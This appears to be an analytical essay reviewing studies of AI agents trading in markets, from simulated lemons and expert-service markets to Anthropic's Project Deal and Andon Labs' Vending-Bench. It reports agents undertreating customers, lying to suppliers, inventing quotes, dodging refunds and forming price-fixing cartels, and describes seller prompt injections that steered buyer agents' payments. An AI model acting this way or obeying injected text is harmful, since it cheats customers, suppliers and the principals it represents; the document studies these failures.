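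In a second version of the market, a seller could attach a warrant to a claim. A warrant on a claim of high quality put $8 of the seller's money at stake. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the $8 if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who lies under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds one quarter.

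| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality products sold | 216 | 365 |
| Low quality sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

About five sixths of the buyers' improvement came from the extra high-quality goods, and most of the rest came from fewer lies. This fits Akerlof's point that hidden quality does harm mainly by keeping good products off the market.

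It is less clear that the stakes caused the change. The totals are exactly what the traders would earn if no seller ever forfeited a stake and each remaining lie earned its full $6. The simplest explanation is that sellers left the warrant off when they lied, since buyers also bought goods without one. A calculating seller could have lied this way every time, so the warrants shouldn't have deterred it. GPT-4o may have lied less because its instructions now discussed honesty and penalties. To restrain a seller that finds this loophole, buyers would have to refuse any high-quality claim without a warrant.

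Lei and colleagues also showed sellers messages about higher platform fees, debts or a price war. Warrants nearly eliminated false sales under pressure from fees or debts, but made little difference in the price war (8.0 false sales per run with warrants, 9.8 without). These smaller effects are uncertain because each condition had five runs and results varied widely between runs.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

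A buyer in TruthMarketTwin discovers the truth after paying, but a car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such services credence goods because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what was needed, even after the work is done.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each consumer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer. The major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the minor one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Experts post a price for each treatment, and consumers choose an expert or stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

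An expert can cheat in three ways. It can undertreat, giving the minor treatment for a major problem. It can overtreat, giving the major treatment for a minor problem. Or it can overcharge, giving the minor treatment and billing for the major one. Verifiability, a rule that lets consumers see which treatment they got, prevents overcharging. Liability, a rule that the expert must solve the problem, prevents undertreatment.

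When the agents met only once and neither rule applied, experts with no stated objective set prices of about 5 and 8, and always planned to charge the higher price for the minor treatment. A consumer who bought would have paid 8 for an even chance of a solution worth 10, an expected loss of 3. Consumers were right not to buy, and none did, so the market collapsed as Akerlof described.

Liability brought every consumer back to the market. Experts charged about 8 for either treatment, which left consumers with 2 and experts with about 4. Some experts still overcharged when they could, but this only moved money from consumers to experts. Erlei and Meub didn't test liability over repeated rounds.

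When consumers can verify which treatment they received, prices should be able to remove an expert's reason to cheat. For example, an expert that charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one earns 1 on either, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. GPT-5.1 consumers didn't choose experts this way. They all bought from experts charging about 4 and 7, who earned more from the minor treatment, and none bought from self-interested experts charging about 5 and 9, who earned the same from both. Avoiding the self-interested experts turned out to be lucky, because they planned to cheat even though they had no financial reason to.

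Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets and compared them with a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, in which people played both roles. In these rounds consumers saw their own payoffs, so they could notice an unsolved problem, though not an unnecessary treatment. The table covers markets where consumers couldn't recognize an expert they had used before. Profits are per person per round.

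| Experts | Rule | Consumers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Price paid | Expert's profit | Consumer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| People | verifiability | 88% | 53% | 5.19 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | none | 77% | 100% | 4.66 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | verifiability | 99% | 100% | 2.70 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
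| Told to maximize own payoff | none | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Told to maximize own payoff | verifiability | 89% | 97% | 2.67 | 0.54 | 1.93 |
| Told to care only about fairness | none | 100% | 2% | 4.37 | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| Told to care only about fairness | verifiability | 94% | 0% | 5.80 | 0.85 | 4.04 |
| Told to maximize the joint payoff | none | 100% | 6% | 3.43 | −0.82 | 6.23 |
| Told to maximize the joint payoff | verifiability | 100% | 3% | 4.27 | 0.31 | 5.56 |

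Competition lowered prices until most consumers bought, but it didn't make experts honest. Adding a sentence about fairness to the experts' instructions nearly eliminated undertreatment, whereas verifiability barely reduced it. Among people, verifiability cut undertreatment by 20 percentage points, and letting consumers recognize experts cut it by a further 17 points, to 36%. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.1 experts with no objective still undertreated 99% of big problems. Consumers could do little to punish them, because all four experts in a market had the same instructions and switching didn't help.

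The profits need more caution, because human experts received 1.6 in rounds without customers, while the software received nothing. The mix of problems also seems to have varied between conditions. The prices paid and profits reported imply that, among customers of the experts with no objective, about 63% had their problem solved when no rule applied and about 40% did under verifiability. Both figures should be near 50%, because these experts undertreated practically every big problem in both cases.

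With an even mix of problems, consumers would have gained 0.34 per purchase without a rule and 2.30 under verifiability, because the price was much lower. More consumers also bought under verifiability, so total income should have risen. Erlei and Meub report that it fell, and conclude that verifiability often harms markets of software agents. That conclusion may largely reflect which problems the consumers happened to have.

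An honest expert also has to make money for its principal. Experts told to maximize the joint payoff lost 0.82 per round when no rule applied, so no firm could keep running them. Under verifiability, fair experts earned slightly more than experts given no objective. But they competed only with other fair experts, so the experiment doesn't show whether one honest expert could stay in business against three dishonest ones.

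### The seller's lie or the buyer's belief

If buyers lose money because they believe sellers' claims, a more sceptical buying agent would prevent those losses. One way to test this is to calculate how much buyers would have saved by ignoring every claim.

They would probably have saved little in the grocery bargains. The uninformed side was already getting most of the gain, and the buyers exploited by trained sellers needed to stay within their own price limits, which doesn't depend on whether they believe the seller.

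In TruthMarketTwin, with ratings alone, false claims cost buyers about $183 per run, but true high-quality claims earned them $864. Buyers who believed no one would have avoided the loss but given up the much larger gain. They needed to be selective and avoid sellers whose high-quality claims had mostly been false. That would have protected the individual buyer and, if enough buyers did it, given ratings some influence over sellers.

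In the expert market, dishonest treatment destroyed value, and the buyer's share of the loss depended on how much they trusted the expert. Treating a big problem properly creates a gain of 4, while undertreating it creates a loss of 2. Always undertreating therefore wastes 3 per customer on average, whatever the price. A consumer who expects undertreatment should pay at most 3.40, since they get 1.60 by staying out of the market. When no rule applied, customers of the experts with no objective paid 4.66, so they overpaid by at least 1.26 each because they trusted the experts. Better judgement would have saved them that money, but only honest treatment could have prevented the loss of 3.

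### Agents that sincerely overstate their ability

A claim can also be false without anybody lying. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes an agent that hires another to summarize the clauses of a contract that set out who compensates whom. The second agent runs on a cheaper model, writes fluent legal prose and mixes up the parties. It has no doubts to report, and an honesty test would find nothing wrong with it because its statements match what it takes to be true.

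Agents commonly publish their skills and call each other through the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standards. Under these standards, an advertisement describes how to request a service but not how often the result is right, so a reliable agent and an overconfident one can publish the same description. If buyers pay both the same, the reliable agent earns nothing extra to cover the cost of being reliable, and Akerlof's argument applies. Errors also accumulate when agents subcontract. Three agents in a row that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct final result only 61% of the time, if their errors are independent.

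Mittal proposes that agents publish evidence of their reliability, that buyers test them and that a shared record follow their results. In his model, a reliable provider earns g more than an unreliable one when buyers can tell them apart. Passing a test costs a capable provider k and an incapable one k + c. The test separates them if

k < g < k + c

Suppose buyers pay $10 for translations from a firm they know to be reliable and $4 otherwise, so g, the gain from being known as reliable, is $6. A trial job costs a good firm $1, but a poor firm would have to spend $8 on a better model to pass. The good firm takes the trial because it keeps $9 instead of $4. The poor firm declines because it would keep only $2, less than the $4 it earns without the trial.

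This argument depends on providers knowing how good they are, but a sincere overclaimer doesn't know. A firm that wrongly believes its translations are good will take the trial and expect to pass. The trial still protects the buyer, because the firm fails it, but its cost doesn't discourage the firm from applying. A warrant has the same limitation, because an overconfident seller will stake $8 on its claim. The buyer gets the money only if somebody notices the mistake.

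Mittal used a simulation rather than measuring real agents. It assigns providers a reliability of 55% or 92% and assumes that somebody can check every answer, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how common the problem is. His most useful proposal for buyers is to slip in a few tasks whose answers they already know. The retailer could include a hundred product descriptions that a human has already translated, and repeat the check whenever the firm changes its model. Asking a second agent to review the work is a weaker safeguard, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

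## Buyer agents in the Magentic Marketplace

A buyer's losses also depend on how widely its agent searches before paying. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers released a simulated market that tests this, in which language-model agents represent 100 customers and 300 businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one with Mexican restaurants and one with contractors.

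### How a purchase works

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating at a restaurant. The customer's agent searches the market and gets a list of business names and short descriptions. It can then message any of these businesses to ask about menus, prices and amenities. A business agent answers with text or an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent buys by paying for a proposal. Businesses can't contact customers first, and the market has no refunds or reviews.

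The researchers score a purchase by the customer's utility,

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what the customer would gain from having the whole need met, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $10 on average, V is $20. Paying $9 for an order that fits gains the customer $11, but paying $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. It punishes a bad fit far more than a high price, since a missing amenity costs this customer $20 and a price $1 too high costs $1.

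### Good results with few options, worse with many

Under perfect search, the agent starts with the three businesses that best match the request and only has to ask for the remaining information. GPT-4.1 came very close to the highest possible welfare. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same experiments, reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also came close.

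Under realistic search, the agent writes its own queries and pages through results ten at a time. All the commercial models did worse this way, but they still beat a simple rule that buys from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. The rule compares all the prices without considering amenities, so the agents must have gained something by asking questions. Among the open models, GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market, while Qwen3-14b often stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without comparing them.

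The researchers then varied how many search results the agent received, from 3 to 100. The highest possible welfare was about 2,200, or $22 per customer. The figures below are approximate.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10 to 15 |
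| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5 to 10 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Microsoft gives GPT-5's final figure as 1,400 in one place, but 1,100 fits the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report.

The researchers call the decline a paradox of choice. The name is a little misleading, because most of the additional options were useless. The market has three businesses for each customer, built around that customer's order, and the researchers chose the orders so that a proposal tailored to one customer would not satisfy another. Once an agent has found those three, the other 97 results mostly give it more chances to make a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Its welfare fell by $12 per customer, which is too much to be explained by slightly high prices.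 The result could be different in a market where the hundredth supplier might be the best one.

Sending more messages didn't solve the problem either. Gemini sent 110 messages, about one per business, so it could have asked few follow-up questions.

### The first proposal

A separate test measured which proposal an agent accepts when several businesses make one. The table shows the share of purchases that went to the first, second and third proposals to arrive.

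| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first proposal, accepting it 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. Position in the search results mattered much less, and the commercial models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list.

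Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Answering first clearly helps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each model may have made only about 15 purchases. If a single purchase had gone the other way, Claude's ratio would have been 13 to 2 instead of 14 to 1.

The paper also concludes that speed matters more than quality, but this test doesn't establish that. The paper doesn't report whether the competing sellers differed in price or quality. If they were identical, as in the test of search position, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first proposal. A better test would make the second proposal $2 cheaper and measure whether the agent waits for it.

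### When the first offer is good enough

A buyer agent that pays for the first proposal it receives is trusting the seller that the order matches the request and that the price is about as good as other sellers would offer. It trusts too much if checking either one would have been worth the effort.

The price is the easier one to work out. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12 and each quote costs the buyer c in messages and waiting. With an offer of p in hand, the chance that another quote is cheaper is (p − 8)/4, and if it is, the average saving is (p − 8)/2. The expected saving from one more quote is therefore

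(p − 8)²/8

and asking is worthwhile as long as this exceeds c. The buyer should accept the first offer at or below

p* = 8 + √(8c)

| Cost per quote | Accept at or below | Average number of quotes | Price plus quotes | Price plus quote if the buyer takes the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $8.28 | 14 | $8.28 | $10.01 |
| 10 cents | $8.89 | 4.5 | $8.89 | $10.10 |
| 50 cents | $10.00 | 2 | $10.00 | $10.50 |
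| $2 | $12.00 | 1 | $12.00 | $12.00 |

The best rule in every row is to take the first acceptable offer, so whether the habit is a mistake depends on how the agent decides what is acceptable. A customer who values the order at $20 gains something at any price in this market, so an agent that accepts any gain will always take the first offer. When each quote costs a cent, that wastes $1.73. The calculation assumes a long line of sellers, but even with only three it would be worth getting all three quotes, since the lowest price averages $9.

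The agents in the simulation could easily have done better. Their instructions included the average total price of the items they wanted, so they could have turned down any offer above it. In the example, that would mean getting two quotes on average and paying $9.

Checking that a restaurant fits the request matters more than getting a second quote. Suppose half the restaurants with the right menu lack the outdoor seating the customer wants. If the agent pays $10 without asking, the customer has an even chance of getting $20 in value, so the expected gain is zero. If the agent asks first and buys only when the answer is yes, the expected gain is $5. Asking about seating is therefore worth $5 if the seller answers honestly, while a second quote on a $10 offer is worth 50 cents.

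*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes when stopping early is right. In its model, consumers value all products that meet their needs equally, and they inspect products through a series of pass-or-fail checks, each with a cost. If prices are also equal, the first product to pass every check is as good as any other. An agent can then sensibly stop searching, but it trusts too much if it skips the checks.

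Which row of the table applies to a real agent depends mostly on time. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small models bidding in auctions could finish comparing their options for a fraction of a cent, far less than the profit at stake. Waiting can cost much more. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal at least 98% of the time and captured about 95% of the possible gain, but they took about three rounds, and that share fell to about 66% once the researchers charged for the delay. A retailer that needs translations by morning should therefore limit how long it spends collecting quotes.

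### Dishonest sellers

Businesses in the marketplace could also put manipulative text in their descriptions. The experiments compared six kinds of description, including an honest one that served as a comparison. Three used old sales tricks: false credentials, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, text written to look like instructions that the buyer's agent must obey. The stronger injection added a fake emergency and accusations against rivals.

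Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulations. Prompt injection could make GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B send every payment to the dishonest seller. False credentials and invented popularity also won more payments from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger prompt injection, which cut payments to honest sellers in the restaurant market to 1.6 out of a possible 3. Bansal and colleagues group GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but Microsoft describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

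A buyer agent that believes a fake award is too credulous, but a real award would be relevant to its choice. Obeying an injected instruction is a different mistake, because the agent treats the seller's words as if they came from its principal. More scepticism about awards wouldn't prevent this. The agent has to treat everything a seller writes as a claim, never as an order, and ideally the software around it enforces that distinction.

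Even Claude's result is only moderately reassuring, because the manipulative texts were fixed in advance. A real fraudster can try hundreds of versions on the same model and keep whichever works.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have rerun the whole market with their successors. The closest test is Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which includes GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash alongside GPT-4.1. One buyer haggles with one seller for up to ten rounds, and the seller's first price is always above the buyer's maximum. With no competing sellers, the test can't show whether newer agents compare offers.

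As a buyer, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of its purchases, neither gathering information nor pushing for a better price. The three newer models bargained diligently in most of theirs but still got poor prices about 90% of the time. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. On a scale from 0, where the seller gets the whole gain from the trade, to 1, where the buyer gets it, all four models averaged close to 0. Telling GPT-5.4 to look after its user raised its score by only 0.12.

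This looks like the opposite of the grocery bargains, in which buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got most of the gain. The opening offer may explain the difference. In the grocery experiment both sides named a price at the same time, while here the buyer always heard a high price first. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a simulated market draws later offers toward it, even those from agents on the other side who have no reason to stay near it. So the first offer may still cost buyers money even though they no longer simply accept it.

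Bansal and colleagues suspected that first-proposal bias reflects a deeper limitation in how models handle decisions over time. Training results suggest that at least some of the weakness in bargaining is a habit that training can change. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling tasks. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price only 3% of the time before training and 78% of the time after. A single version trained on all six tasks scored 0.627 on average, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613.

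Order effects persist, however. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more a seller can charge a shopping agent by adding a marketing cue, and found a bias towards earlier options strong enough that any such measurement has to control for it. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how agents choose hotels and other bookings, interprets a model's preferences only after the model has passed a check for this kind of bias.

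### What a speed advantage does to sellers

Suppose three restaurants each charge $10 for a meal that costs them $6 to make, and buyers take the first proposal 93% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Out of 100 orders, the fastest restaurant gets 93 and earns $372, while the other two share seven orders and $28. The fastest restaurant can make another $93 by spending a dollar less per meal. If a slower restaurant spends a dollar more per meal on better ingredients, most customers never find out, because they have already bought from the fastest one.

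The fastest seller can also raise its price. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond showed that if every buyer must spend even a little time or money to get another quote, each seller can charge slightly more than its rivals without losing the customer in front of it. All sellers reason the same way, so prices climb to what a monopolist would charge. Every seller then charges the same price, and it makes sense to take the first offer. Buyers who compare offers therefore keep prices down for those who don't, but this protection is lost in a market where every agent runs on the same model and accepts offers too quickly.

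A simpler reason honesty suffers is that checking takes time. A contractor's agent that checks the calendar before promising a date will answer later than one that promises immediately, so the faster agent can win the job through carelessness, without meaning to deceive anyone.

The sellers in the simulation couldn't learn or adapt, so all this is a prediction about what would happen if they could. Some evidence suggests that sellers do adapt to machine buyers. *Toolflation* (2026) set up 20 markets in which coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol chose between software tools. Seller agents spontaneously wrote descriptions to appeal to the buying agents, which distorted the market. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) argues that a buying agent can't be judged on its accuracy alone, because sellers will choose their prices and descriptions to suit the way it decides.

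A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals for a minute and then showing them all together in random order. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a market of roughly this kind, in which sellers submit sealed bids and gain nothing by replying quickly. An agent that favours whatever it reads first would still do so, but no seller could secure that position by being fast.

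The marketplace's operator may not want to do this if it takes a percentage of each sale. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* describes a similar conflict in auctions, where the models' mistakes tended to be overbids. Correcting them would have cost sellers between $13 and $55 per decision, so a platform that earns from bids has little reason to correct them. A firm can impose the wait itself by blocking its agent's payments until three proposals have arrived or a deadline has passed.

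## Agents trading real goods in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for one week in December 2025. Its Claude models acted as agents, buying and selling the possessions of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. A bad purchase could therefore affect a real person, unlike in Microsoft's marketplace, where the customers were invented.

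### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic paid each volunteer the $100 as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program called on them in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never consulted their owners.

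Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only the deals in Run A counted, but participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about all four runs.

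In Run A, the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. Each person averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Some deals showed how little the agents had learned from a short interview. For example, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

### What a stronger agent was worth

The two mixed markets show how much an owner gained from having Opus instead of Haiku. The ranges in the last column are rough estimates calculated from the p-values Anthropic reports.

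| Comparison | Difference in price | p-value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus sells the item instead of Haiku (44 items that both sold) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
| Opus sells, adjusted for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Opus buys, adjusted for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 |

The adjusted differences are 12% to 13% of the average price, which was $20.05. For someone who made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, they add up to about $14. The direction of the advantage is fairly well established, but its size could be a few cents or several dollars.

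The experiment's more striking figures are less reliable. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, but this is one item out of hundreds. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the adjusted effect of the buyer's model, probably because it compares different items. Even the adjusted figures may partly reflect skill at finding good opportunities rather than at haggling, as Anthropic points out, though an agent's owner benefits from either.

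Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users (p = 0.001). Haiku users might otherwise have made most of these extra deals. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. Run A, the one that counted, had 186 and the other three averaged 199, so the mixed markets probably didn't trade much less overall.

If both sides of a deal upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the price hardly changes, because the seller's upgrade raises it by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45. Each owner has a reason to pay for a better agent, but most of the advantage disappears once everyone has one. In a real market, the owners would still pay the higher fee to the company that sells the agents.

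### What participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Ratings on opposite sides of 4 cancel out, so the average could be near 4 even if most deals seemed unfair.

Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378). The survey also asked participants to rank the four sets of trades made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's trades and 11 preferred Haiku's.

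Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but the survey could have missed a real difference. With only 28 people, even a 19 to 9 split would not have been statistically significant, and the satisfaction result is compatible with an advantage of up to 0.7 points for Opus. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

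Still, these participants were in a much better position to notice than ordinary customers, because they could compare the results of all four markets, in which the same bike might sell for $38 or $65. A customer whose agent sells a bike once, for $38, has no other price to compare it with.

### Instructions to bargain hard

One owner told his agent to make very low opening offers, while another asked his to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers. Claude read the interviews and identified which owners had asked for aggressive bargaining.

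Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. After accounting for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference well within what chance could produce.

From this, Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. But the estimate for aggressive buyers is so imprecise that a saving of about $3.40 per item remains possible, which is more than the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. Owners also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic also notes a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that prompting affects how well agents perform.

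The agents could follow instructions about style. One owner asked for a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent described wiping away tears while it haggled over a folding bike. But the agent also said in its public request for a bike that it had up to $100 to spend, a limit that a person shopping with their own money would probably have kept private. The seller's agent then asked for $75, and they settled on $65.

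### Fair agents and unfair deals

Two agents can treat each other fairly and still produce an unfair deal for the people they represent. Suppose the folding bike was worth $30 to its seller and $100 to its buyer. Each owner gains $35 at a price of $65, but at $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $62. The agents may have taken turns, told the truth and kept their word at either price. The total gain is $70 in both deals, but the Gini coefficient of the owners' gains rises from 0 at $65 to 0.39 at $38.

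Deception can also lead to an equal split. If the seller's agent raises the price from $38 to $65 by lying about another bidder, the owners now share the gain equally. So honesty between agents and equality between owners need separate checks. A marketplace can check honesty by reading the conversations, but to check equality it has to know what the goods were worth to each owner and which model represented whom.

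Random assignment made the inequality in Project Deal a matter of luck. Outside an experiment, the owner with more money can buy the better agent, and the other owner might lose a little on every deal without any misconduct to complain about.

### What held up trust among colleagues

The agents in Project Deal hardly had to trust each other with money. They agreed on a price, Anthropic adjusted the gift cards, and the owners met to hand over the goods, so no agent could take a payment and disappear. The person who made the receiver's choice from the trust game was an identifiable colleague in the same office.

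Owners had little reason to keep an item after agreeing to sell it, because they would have had to face the buyer at work. Their shared employer had also promised that the exchanges would take place, they had volunteered for the experiment, and most of the sums were small (the median price was $12). The similarity of the models may have helped as well. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, one model sometimes ended up with almost nothing, so the modest gap between Opus and Haiku may understate the gap between unrelated agents.

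Anthropic didn't run a version without these supports, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The settlement and handover probably contributed the most, because they made it hard for an agent to default, whatever its character.

They did less to ensure that agents told the truth. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person chatting online. The lie did no harm, and the visit went ahead. But an agent that invents a house move could also invent a reason for a late payment, and a stranger's agent would have no easy way to check.

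### Vending machines and a single goal

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has created a much harsher setting. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It emails suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handles customers who want refunds. Andon Labs instructs the agent to maximize profits and tells it that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance.

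Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. They could submit complaints to management, which accepted all of them but never acted on any.

Andon Labs has reported on a series of models this year:

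| Month | Model | Price agreements with rivals | Suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | organized a cartel | lied to suppliers, avoided paying refunds |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | fixed prices, less often than earlier models | no deception found, but lost large sums to fraudulent suppliers |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | started every cartel in its games | invented a competing quote |
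| July | Claude Opus 5 | proposed or joined cartels in all six games | invented competing quotes, ignored valid refund requests |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | refused about 30 times | invented past prices, refused refunds |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | none | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| September | Grok 4.7 | none | lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |

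The refunds show how a profit goal can affect people outside the negotiation. According to Claude World, a site that summarizes the February results, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year because it had saved hundreds of dollars. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately left their messages unanswered.

Lies to suppliers often worked. Opus 4.6 promised one supplier that it bought from nobody else and got a 40% discount, while also ordering from competitors. In a more recent case from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the price. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's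 context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, so memory errors don't count.

The price agreements were less stable than the table suggests. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and when Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the management to punish it. If the three agents had been sharing customers equally, the one-cent cut nearly tripled Sol's profit for a day. But if the cut started a price war that wiped out later profits, keeping the agreement would have earned Sol more in total by the third day.

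Opus broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one. Yet Opus finished second to Sol. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi.

Trust between agents can also harm customers, as when agents in a cartel reliably keep a price agreement. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% after one such agreement. Customers paid a cent less when Sol broke its promise.

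Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving its suppliers but trusted them too much. It sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. But an honest agent doesn't have to be this trusting. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and earned an average of $15,515 when running a machine without rivals, more than any other model.

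### Instruction, model or setting

Models given the same instruction to maximize profit behaved very differently in the same games, so that instruction probably doesn't fully explain why the traders in Anthropic's office were helpful and those in the Arena formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Fable 5 started every price agreement, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. The model therefore matters a great deal, although the samples are small. In another set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

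Andon Labs tells every agent in Vending-Bench that nothing counts except the money, so the benchmark can't show how much that instruction contributes. Erlei and Meub's expert market suggests it could be a lot, since one sentence about fairness almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5.1. The weak effect of aggressive instructions in Project Deal is not good evidence against this, because those owners asked only for a bargaining style and still had to meet the other party.

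Opus 4.5 took part in both experiments. It traded politely for Anthropic's employees in December, and by February it was one of the competitors that Opus 4.6 had recruited into a cartel, according to Claude World. The model hadn't changed, so the instruction, the setting or both must explain the difference. Opportunity was surely part of it, because three sellers of identical water can profit by agreeing on a price every day for a year, while the owner of a used snowboard has few rivals to collude with.

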